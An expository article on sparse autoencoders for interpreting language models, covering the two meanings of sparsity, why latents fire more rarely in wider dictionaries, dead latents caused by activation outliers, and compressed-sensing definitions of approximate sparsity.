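# Rare features in large sparse autoencoders and the assumption that neural representations are approximately sparse

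## Sparse autoencoders and the two meanings of sparsity

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to break down the internal state of a larger one. That state is a long list of numbers, which the autoencoder rewrites as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns from a learned set that can contain millions. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks do what they do, have used sparse autoencoders mainly on language models since 2023.

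A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token. This list is the activation vector, and its length, d, depends on the model and the layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, analyzed a one-layer model in which d was 512.

Such a vector is hard to interpret one number at a time. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, researchers call the numbers neurons. Some neurons track a recognisable property of the input, but many do not. One neuron in the model studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an image classifier, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons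 polysemantic, and an observer who knows that one of them is active learns very little about the input.

### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

Two hypotheses offer an alternative to analyzing a network neuron by neuron. Both are about features, which are properties of the input that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French".

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space of activation vectors, and the feature's strength is how far the vector extends along that direction. When two features are present, their contributions add. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this additivity in *From superposition to sparse codes* by giving a vision network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the vectors for the two separate pictures was close to the vector for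 the joint picture. Across ten such examples, the additivity was statistically significant in the network's representation and absent in the raw pixels.

The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Even random directions are usually nearly perpendicular when d is large. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, notes that the overlap (cosine) between two of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. At d = 4,096 that is about 0.016. The remaining overlap causes interference, because a strong feature looks like a weak activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

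Whether sharing dimensions between features is worth the interference depends on how rare the features are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

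*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which two on-off features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, and each is present independently with probability p. A positive h means that only the first feature is present, and a negative h means that only the second is. Zero is read as neither, which is wrong only when both are present and cancel out, with probability p². This reading recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 0.99 for features present on one input in a hundred but only 0.57 for features present on three in ten. The high recovery for rare features depends on the nonlinear threshold at zero, since the best purely linear reading recovers half the variance however rare the features are.

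Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since with more features than neurons some neurons have to represent several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored on perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues found that training can also favour polysemantic neurons in a model without superposition. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one feature, but only ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes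 contributes in a trained network.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If both hypotheses hold, the units to look for are directions. Dictionary learning is the search for a set of directions such that each of many given vectors is a sum of a few of them. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms but settled on a weaker algorithm, the sparse autoencoder, partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that an algorithm much more powerful than a network layer might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

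Let x be an activation vector and let n be a number much larger than d. The autoencoder has two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. E is an n-by-d matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output z is a list of n non-negative numbers, most of them zero after training. The second line is the decoder. Each of the n columns of D is a direction in the original space, and the decoder adds up those columns, weighted by the entries of z, to produce an approximation x̂. The reconstruction error is x − x̂.

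A latent is one entry of z together with its column of D. The full set of columns is the dictionary, and n is its size or width. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", including Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. *Position* (2025), which argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. This usage obscures the disputed question of whether latents match features of the network. A latent exists once an autoencoder has been trained, whereas a feature is a hypothesis about the network under study. A given latent may match one feature, a fragment of one, a mixture or nothing. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, using "latent" for a learned component and "feature" for a property of the model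 that the component may capture.

Training needs a reason to leave most latents at zero. The version that Bricken and colleagues used minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ, and a larger λ buys more sparsity with worse reconstruction. The quantity people actually care about is the number of active latents, whose average over tokens goes by the name L0. But a count moves in jumps and has no useful gradient, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, and the L1 sum stands in for it.

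*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) describes two side effects of the L1 penalty. First, halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty without changing x̂, so the columns are usually held at length one. The second effect, shrinkage, remains even when the lengths are fixed. Suppose a single latent is active, with activation z, and the vector extends a distance s along its direction. The loss is then (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the strength by λ/2, and it switches the latent off when s is smaller than λ/2.

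Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, working at OpenAI, removed the penalty. Their encoder is

z = TopK(E(x − b))

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared reconstruction error alone. With an L1 penalty, L0 is an outcome of training, and the experimenter has to tune λ to get the value wanted. Under TopK, L0 is simply k, chosen in advance, and every token gets the same number of active latents whether it is a comma or the name of a protein.

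Later designs loosen that last condition. BatchTopK selects the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, which fixes only the average number of active latents per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it. Current work uses a mix of designs. For example, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models select an output language, uses JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma models and TopK autoencoders for Qwen and Llama.

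### Few latents per token, few tokens per latent

All of these methods act on the number of latents active on one token. But a latent can also be called sparse if it is active on few tokens. Neuroscientists have separate terms for the two senses. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, which models the visual cortex, uses "population sparseness" to mean that few neurons are active at any given time and "lifetime sparseness" to mean that each neuron responds to few stimuli. In an autoencoder, L0 measures population sparseness, and a latent's firing rate, the fraction of tokens on which it is active, measures lifetime sparseness.

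Counting active latents connects the two meanings of sparsity. In this example, the dictionary has ten latents, the TopK rule uses k = 2, and the text has five tokens. A 1 marks an active latent.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| river | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
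| froze | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| January | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Firing rate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The grid holds ten 1s, two in each of the five token rows. The number of 1s in a latent's column is five times its firing rate, so the ten firing rates sum to 10/5, or 2. Their mean is 2/10, or 0.2.

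The same count works for any grid. With T tokens and n latents, the rows contain T × L0 active entries in total. Latent i, with firing rate pᵢ, accounts for T × pᵢ of them. Hence

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = L0, and the mean firing rate = L0/n.

The derivation does not depend on language, the network or the quality of the autoencoder. If the toy dictionary gains ten more latents and k stays at 2, the mean firing rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 on any text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes an autoencoder for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with 33,554,432 latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on the average token, so the mean firing rate was below one token in 110,000. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, also treats the lower firing rates of its wider dictionaries as expected, because k stays at 50 while n grows. A low mean firing rate in a wide autoencoder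 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network has rare features.

The identity does not determine how the rates spread around their average. In the grid above, one latent fires on four tokens out of five and half the dictionary never fires. If "The" instead activated latents 1 and 2, "river" latents 3 and 4, and so on down to "January" with 9 and 10, every latent would have a rate of exactly 0.2, but L0 and the mean rate would be unchanged. Any information about the network has to come from the shape of the distribution of rates, from which tokens activate which latents, and from how well the sums reconstruct the vectors.

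The identity also concerns only whether a latent is on or off. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, another study of the visual cortex, warns that lifetime and population sparseness can correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes. This doesn't contradict the identity, because the study's measure, one minus the squared mean response divided by the mean squared response, also depends on how strongly units respond. For pure on-off responses, a latent with firing rate p scores 1 − p, and a token with k of n latents active scores 1 − k/n. The two averages then agree exactly if every latent fires at least once, so the divergence comes from response strengths.

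An autoencoder can also impose sparsity by column instead of by row. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014), an earlier work on images, keeps only the largest responses of each unit across a batch of, say, 100 images, up to a set percentage. Every unit then has to fire on some image in every batch, so none goes permanently silent. At 5 percent, a layer of 128 units would have an average of 6.4 active per image, since 5 percent of 128 is 6.4. TopK fixes the number of active latents per token but not how often each latent fires, so some may fire constantly and others never.

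### A property of the network or of the tool

A TopK autoencoder with k = 50 describes every vector with 50 latents, even a vector of random noise. This sparsity is built into the autoencoder, so it cannot show that the network composed the vector from about 50 things. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did not take a side, though they thought it telling that similar features appeared in different models.

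Accurate reconstruction rules out some possibilities but does not establish that activations are approximately sparse. Gao and colleagues point to a limiting case in which an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 can reconstruct every vector perfectly by spreading latents densely through the whole space, yet reveals no structure. Approximate sparsity must therefore mean that each activation vector lies close to a sum of a few directions from one fixed dictionary of bounded size. An autoencoder also assumes that features are one-dimensional and that the data are sufficient to determine their directions. Shi and colleagues note that it can still return a reconstruction when those assumptions fail.

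Researchers have given four broad answers to the question of whether the network itself represents each input with only a few active features. The first is that it does, by combining a few features from a very large set in each activation vector, and that wider dictionaries capture the rarer features. The second is that many features are curves or surfaces in several dimensions, and that a large autoencoder divides each of them among many latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models this allocation mathematically. The third is that activations have both a sparse part and a dense part, and that latents active on a large share of tokens reflect something real in the network. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines these dense latents as those active on more than a tenth of tokens. The fourth, sceptical answer is that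 the sparsity comes from the autoencoder, which would produce a similar-looking dictionary from data with no sparse structure.

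## Why units fire more rarely in larger autoencoders

Latents tend to fire more rarely in wider autoencoders for three reasons. First, the number of active latents per token stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows, so each latent fires on a smaller share of tokens on average. Second, a wider dictionary has room for latents that respond to concepts that are rarer in the text. Third, some latents never fire because their training failed. Only the second reason is evidence about rare features in the network.

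### A constant number of active latents

The mean firing rate is L0/n, so it falls whenever n grows faster than L0. The three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 all had fewer than 300 active latents on the average token. The team counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. Dead latents add almost nothing to the sum of the firing rates, so the mean rate among live latents is L0 divided by the number of live latents.

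| Latents | Dead | Live | Mean rate among live latents, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 token in 3,400 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million | 1 token in 9,100 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 token in 39,000 |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. If L0 was the same in both, the mean firing rate among live latents fell about 11-fold. It would have fallen 32-fold if 2 percent of latents had been dead in each dictionary.

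The same division works for newer, openly available autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of autoencoders that Google DeepMind (2025) released that December for its Gemma 3 models. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and about a million latents, with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. At an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on about one token in 330 in the smallest dictionary and about one in 21,000 in the largest. The rate also depends heavily on L0. In a dictionary of a million latents, the average latent fires once in 7,000 tokens at an L0 of 150 and once in 105,000 at an L0 of 10.

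*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite from the Qwen Team for its own language models, varies both the number of latents and k. For two of the models, it pairs 32,768 latents with k = 50 and 131,072 latents with k = 100. The wider dictionary has four times as many latents, but its mean firing rate is only halved, from one token in 660 to one in about 1,300, because k doubles.

Designers can keep the mean rate constant by raising k in step with n only up to a point, because n can grow to millions while k has to stay well below a few thousand. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with d = 768, they found that autoencoders with k = 512 had many latents that fired on a large share of tokens.

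### The shape of the distribution

Gao and colleagues counted activations over 15 million tokens and found that the logarithm of the firing rate was roughly Gaussian. The histogram had one peak, whereas Bricken and colleagues had found more than one for their earlier autoencoders. With k fixed, the peak moved to lower rates as n grew.

When the logarithms of latents' firing rates follow a Gaussian distribution, the rates themselves are very skewed, so a typical latent fires much less often than the mean rate. For example, if one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, the mean rate is about 14 times the median.

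*Llama Scope* shows the same shift toward rarer firing between its dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 latents. Because k is fixed at 50, the mean firing rate must fall from one token in 655 to one in 2,621, whatever the latents respond to.

Training choices also affect the highest and lowest firing rates. McDougall and colleagues measured rates over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that most latents fired rarely, with long tails in the distribution. None fired on more than 10 percent of tokens, because the team had added a penalty that eliminated such latents. Gao and colleagues gave extra training to any latent that had not fired for ten million tokens, so they regard one in ten million as, in a sense, the minimum rate.

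Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a different curve to the autoencoders that Gao and colleagues had published. Ayonrinde ranked the latents from most to least frequent and modelled the firing rate of the i-th as proportional to

1/(i + β)^α

This is a version of Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item in a population is about 1/i as frequent as the most common one. For GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde found α ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8. The curve fitted the whole distribution with an R² of 0.982 and ranks 100 to 20,000 with an R² of 0.996. Sorting the latents guarantees a falling curve, so a high R² is a fairly weak test of the exact shape.

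The offset β keeps the predicted firing rates of the most frequent latents from exceeding one per token, the maximum possible. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, a pure 1/i law whose rates add up to 32 would require the top latent to fire 2.9 times per token. With β = 6.8, the top latent's rate is about 0.49. This is close to the rate Gao and colleagues observed in GPT-2 small, where the most frequent latent was active on about 40 percent of tokens.

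The Gaussian and Zipf descriptions differ most for rare latents. Under a 1/i law, each tenfold drop in firing rate brings ten times as many latents, up to the size of the dictionary. Under a Gaussian, the number of latents peaks and then falls as they get rarer. The Zipf curve fits worst for the rarest latents, which depart considerably from it beyond rank 20,000. Ayonrinde suggests that these latents fire too rarely because they got too few training updates. If that is right, the thin lower side of the Gaussian is partly a product of training.

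The frequency exponent may also differ between latents and the network's features. Researchers often assume that the i-th most common feature occurs at a rate proportional to i^(−a), where a is this exponent. *SynthSAEBench* sets a to 0.5 for its artificial features, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.0005. This exponent is a design decision, and Ayonrinde's fit to latents suggests a much steeper decline.

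### Common concepts get latents first

Templeton and colleagues tested which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods get latents. They used 100 to 200 concepts per category, each with a single-word name that had few other common meanings. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. The team estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the autoencoders' training data.

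Common concepts were more likely than rare ones to have latents. In each autoencoder, a concept became more than 50 percent likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents. This threshold was slightly less than once in a million tokens for the smallest autoencoder and slightly less than once in 12 million for the largest. The threshold was similar in all four categories. When the team multiplied the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three autoencoders roughly coincided.

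As a rule of thumb, Templeton and colleagues expect a dictionary to need about a billion live latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If 65 percent of its latents were dead, as in their largest autoencoder, it would need almost three billion in total.

The rule also implies that larger autoencoders need more training data. Suppose an autoencoder needs m examples of a concept to learn a latent for it. A concept that occurs once in N tokens then requires about mN tokens, so the data needed for N latents grows in proportion to N. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so it grows as N². Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 85 times the data and, if the share of dead latents stayed the same, about 7,000 times the compute.

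Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens their autoencoders needed to converge grew more slowly than the number of latents, n, rising as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. If each token activates a fixed number of latents, k, the number of training examples per latent falls as n^−0.35 for GPT-4, so an autoencoder with ten times as many latents gives each one only 45 percent as many examples. They concluded that this trend has to break down at some size, since the examples per latent would otherwise approach zero.

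The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different goals. Gao and colleagues tracked the average reconstruction error, which is barely affected by a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another insensitive average, loss recovered, for autoencoders with about 64,000 latents for Qwen3-8B. Loss recovered measures how much of the language model's predictive performance survives when reconstructions replace the original vectors. A hundredfold increase in the training budget raised it only from 0.984 to 0.989. An autoencoder can therefore look fully trained on such a measure while lacking latents for rare concepts.

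#### Why the threshold is so far below the mean rate

In the largest Claude autoencoder, the average live latent fires at most once in 39,000 tokens, yet a concept that occurs only once in about 12 million tokens has an even chance of having its own latent. The average firing rate is L0 divided by the number of live latents, and the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of a latent is roughly one divided by that number. The two rates therefore differ by a factor of roughly L0, which is at most 300.

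A few frequent latents pull up the mean, which explains part of the gap. Suppose the firing frequencies of the 11.7 million live latents fell as 1/i with rank i, with an L0 of 300 and no latent firing more than once per token. The rarest would then fire about 14 times less often than the mean, or once in 560,000 tokens. That is still about 20 times the threshold frequency.

The rest probably comes from counting different things. The search counted occurrences of one written name, but a latent can fire on several tokens around a name, on descriptions that omit it, and on text in other languages. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active one on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language Templeton and colleagues tried, and it also fired weakly on other tourist attractions. So a latent for a concept at the threshold may well fire much more often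 than the concept's name occurs.

#### What the threshold implies about the network

If autoencoders allocate latents in order of concept frequency, the coinciding curves can be used to estimate how steeply frequency falls with rank. An autoencoder with N live latents would cover the N most common concepts, so if frequency falls as rank to the power −a, the threshold falls as N to the power −a. The observed threshold is roughly proportional to 1/N, which implies a ≈ 1. With a = 0.5, the 11-fold increase in live latents would have lowered the threshold only 3.4-fold. Templeton and colleagues mention the link to Zipf's law only as speculation.

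A rare concept may lack a latent because the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of it or because Claude represents it weakly. It is unclear which, because the autoencoders' training data closely resembled Claude's. The word search also produced some false positives, as with the element lead.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, and it could name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet the team found latents in its largest autoencoder for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. They took this as a sign that Claude has many more features than they had found, and that larger autoencoders might extract them.

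A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by a latent for large non-capital cities together with one for places in New York state. Combinations of other latents could likewise represent the missing boroughs. The 60 percent figure therefore shows that the dictionary lacks dedicated latents for known concepts, but it doesn't show that Claude has a separate direction for every borough.

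Wider dictionaries may also contain rarer latents without covering any new concepts. A broad latent can split into several narrower ones. An autoencoder can also divide a feature manifold (a feature whose values fill a curve or surface) among many latents that each cover a small piece.

Latents in wider dictionaries also miss more of the text they should respond to, but this effect is smaller. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines 29 autoencoders from Google's first Gemma Scope suite. Average sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on text matching its apparent meaning, was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of a million. A drop of that size would lower firing rates by 7 or 8 percent, so misses explain very little of the 16-fold decline in mean firing rate that this increase in width causes at the same L0.

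### Latents that never fire

A latent that is off contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its encoder weights usually leaves it off. If this is true for every token, gradient descent has no signal for adjusting those weights. The latent then stays dead unless other parts of the autoencoder change enough to switch it on.

Reports from 2024 differ widely on how common dead latents are. In April, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that fewer than 1 percent of latents were dead at the end of training, without special measures to revive them. The team had scaled dictionaries to several million latents without problems, but warned that its method for setting initial weights might fail at larger sizes. In May, Templeton and colleagues reported that 35 percent of latents were dead in a dictionary of 4 million and 65 percent in one of 34 million. In June, Gao and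 colleagues reported that up to 90 percent were dead without countermeasures in tests on GPT-2 small.

Gao and colleagues reduced this with two changes. They started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the error left by the others. Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. The method selects the dead latents with the largest values before TopK, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate ê of the error. The total loss is

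‖e‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. This gives dead latents a gradient for about 10 percent more computation. With both changes, only 7 percent of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4.

Ayonrinde argues that the auxiliary loss acts too late, because it ignores latents that fire too rarely but are not yet dead. Such a latent gets few updates, becomes less useful and fires even less, until it stops altogether. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the quarter of latents that fire least often and fires at less than 60 percent of the rate the Zipf curve predicts. One proposed remedy extends the auxiliary loss to dying latents. Another, Feature Choice, assigns each latent a set number of tokens per batch according to the Zipf curve, which guarantees that every latent fires. But because the designer chooses the distribution of firing rates in Feature Choice,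 researchers studying rare features can't learn anything about the network from that distribution.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wide autoencoders can be trained with few dead latents. The Qwen Team used the auxiliary loss with α = 1/32 and filtered out activation vectors of extreme length. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* had widths of up to 131,072, and almost all of them had a negligible number of dead latents by the end of training.

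*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a very different outcome for Qwen3-8B, one of the same language models. With about 16,000 latents and 50 million tokens, 77.4 percent of the latents were dead. Tripling the number of latents at the same L0 raised the dead share to 89.4 percent, so the number of live latents grew only about 1.4-fold. Selecting latents by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation vector, lowered the dead share to 28.2 percent at the original size. The contrast with *Qwen-Scope* suggests that the dead share depends heavily on the training method, even for a single language model.

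The number of active latents, k, also matters. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that autoencoders with a smaller k took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially in wide dictionaries. Some of the sparsest autoencoders never had all their latents in use, even with the auxiliary loss.

#### Outliers that decide which latents die

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) asked why the same autoencoder design works on some networks and fails on others. With identical settings, they got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72 percent on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They traced the difference to activation outliers, which are dimensions of the activation vector that hold a large and nearly constant value on every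 input.

Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose initial encoder weight on that dimension is +0.01 starts with a constant contribution of +10, which swamps everything else, so it fires on every input. A latent with a weight of −0.01 starts at −10 and never fires. In general, if μ is the mean activation vector and w is a latent's encoder direction, the latent's value before ReLU or TopK is

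w·(x − μ) + w·μ

Only the first term depends on the input. When μ is large, the constant second term can determine before training begins whether the latent will fire.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of outliers with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. A latent is dead at the start if its constant term is so negative that even the largest fluctuation in the sample cannot bring it above zero. For random initial directions and Gaussian fluctuations, the probability of this is

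Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. The formula gives almost no dead latents at γ = 1, about 20 percent at γ = 5 and 39 percent at γ = 15. It approaches 50 percent as γ grows, since about half of all random directions point away from the mean.

TopK makes the problem worse, because a latent also has to rank among the k largest on at least one input. When γ is large, the same few latents rank highest on almost every input. The probability of being dead is then approximately

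Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

For k = 64, n = 8,192 and γ = 15, the formula gives about 98 percent of latents dead at initialisation. Simon and colleagues found 98 percent dead at initialisation on AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15. The formula also shows why extra width can be wasted. At γ = 5 and k = 64, about 480 of 8,192 latents would be alive at initialisation, while a dictionary 16 times as wide would have only about 950 live latents.

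Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ correlated strongly with the initial share of dead latents, with rank correlations of 0.82 for deaths from negative values and 0.89 for deaths under TopK. In experiments on synthetic data, latents that were dead only because they ranked too low revived within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant latents shrank. Latents whose values were always negative recovered only as training slowly moved the offset b toward the mean. With γ at 30 or above, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after two million steps. The auxiliary loss does little to revive latents with negative values because it also applies ReLU, which gives them no gradient.

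The direct remedy is to set b to the centre of the activations before training. This lowered the share of initially dead latents from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3, and from 83 percent to almost zero on ESM3, a protein model. Removing the supposed cause therefore prevented most of the deaths, which is strong evidence for the mechanism. Centring also improved the dictionaries. On ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

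Besides outliers, variance concentrated in a few directions can also cause dead latents. In the genomic model Evo1, 73 percent of latents were dead at initialisation even after centring. Only 4 of its 4,096 principal components carry 99 percent of the variance, so only latents aligned with those directions rank highly. Rescaling the data to equalise variance across directions eliminated the dead latents.

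It is also unclear how far outliers explain why 65 percent of the latents in the largest Claude autoencoder are dead. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tested, but their dictionaries were far smaller, and outsiders cannot compute γ for Claude 3 Sonnet because its activations are not public. Too little training is another possible cause, since Templeton and colleagues chose the number of steps to minimise the loss for a fixed amount of compute, which does not ensure that every latent gets enough examples.

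#### Telling dead latents from rare ones

Some silent latents may work properly but respond to something very rare. *Llama Scope*, which used no auxiliary loss, treats a dictionary as satisfactory if about 10 percent of its latents stay silent over 100,000 tokens, and it attributes that silence to both very rare features and failed training. A latent that fires once in a million tokens has a 90 percent chance of staying silent over 100,000 tokens, but almost no chance of staying silent over ten million.

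The usual test counts a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in ten million tokens, which is too short for rarer concepts. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens has only about a 1 percent chance of firing during the test, so researchers would almost always count it as dead. The auxiliary loss would then train it to reduce the remaining reconstruction error, which could destroy a working latent. Dictionaries large enough to represent such rare concepts will need a much longer test.

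## What approximate sparsity means and when a sparse code can be recovered

An autoencoder can find a rare feature only if the activation vectors that contain it are close to sums of a few directions and the autoencoder can identify those directions. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, covers both conditions. It studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from far fewer measurements. In a network, the list holds the strengths of all the features, and the measurements are the d entries of the activation vector.

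### Exact and approximate sparsity

Let A be the matrix whose n columns are the features' unit-length directions, and let f be the list of the features' strengths on one token. If features simply add, the activation vector is x = Af. The list f is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero.

Kutyniok (2012), in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, calls exact sparsity unrealistic for applications. A list with 50 entries of 1 and 10,000 entries of 0.001 is not 50-sparse, although the small entries hold only 0.02 percent of its squared length. The usual remedy is to measure how much is lost by keeping only k entries. The best k-term error of f is

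σₖ(f) = the smallest ‖f − g‖ over all k-sparse lists g

and the best g simply keeps the k largest entries of f. A list is compressible, or approximately sparse, if this error falls quickly as k grows.

Here are two lists of eight strengths. The compressible one is 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, and the dense one is 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6. Neither contains a zero, so a count of non-zero entries gives eight for both. The share of squared length lost is very different:

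| Entries kept | Compressible list | Dense list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 50% |

Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) model a compressible list with a power law in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*. The i-th largest entry is at most a constant times i^(−r), with r above 1, and the best k-term error then falls as k^(1/2 − r). With r = 2, keeping ten times as many entries cuts the error about 32-fold. The exponent r describes how strengths fall off within one token and is unrelated to the frequency exponent a.

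Nobody can observe f in a real language model, so a testable version of the assumption has to be about x. For a dictionary D, the relevant quantity is

the smallest ‖x − Dz‖² / ‖x‖² over all lists z with at most k non-zero entries

Approximate sparsity is the claim that this share, averaged over tokens, is small for some dictionary of bounded size and some k far below d. Finding the best k columns is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. A trained autoencoder's error is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum error for its dictionary.

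### Dictionary size, active features and error

If n is unlimited, the claim is true of any data, as the infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 showed. For a finite sample, one column per vector is enough. O'Neill and Klindt (2024) note in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that K-means clustering is equivalent to sparse coding with a single active unit. K-means replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster, so with enough clusters it approximates any dataset closely.

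The claim is equally empty without a limit on k, since any d independent columns together rebuild every vector exactly.

The claim can fail when n and k are both limited. Suppose the vectors are random and spread evenly over all directions in 512 dimensions. With k = 1, a dictionary would need more than 10^255 columns to reduce the error to 10 percent. Larger values of k help, but the error can remain large. With ten million columns and k = 100, there are about 10^542 possible sets of active columns. A counting argument shows that in 4,096 dimensions, even the best of those sets captures at most about 52 percent of the squared length of a typical random vector. Making the dictionary ten times as wide raises that limit only to about 57 percent.

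Real activation vectors are spread unevenly, and much of their variance may lie in a few directions. That would lower the error even without sparsity, so a fair comparison needs random vectors with the same variances and correlations.

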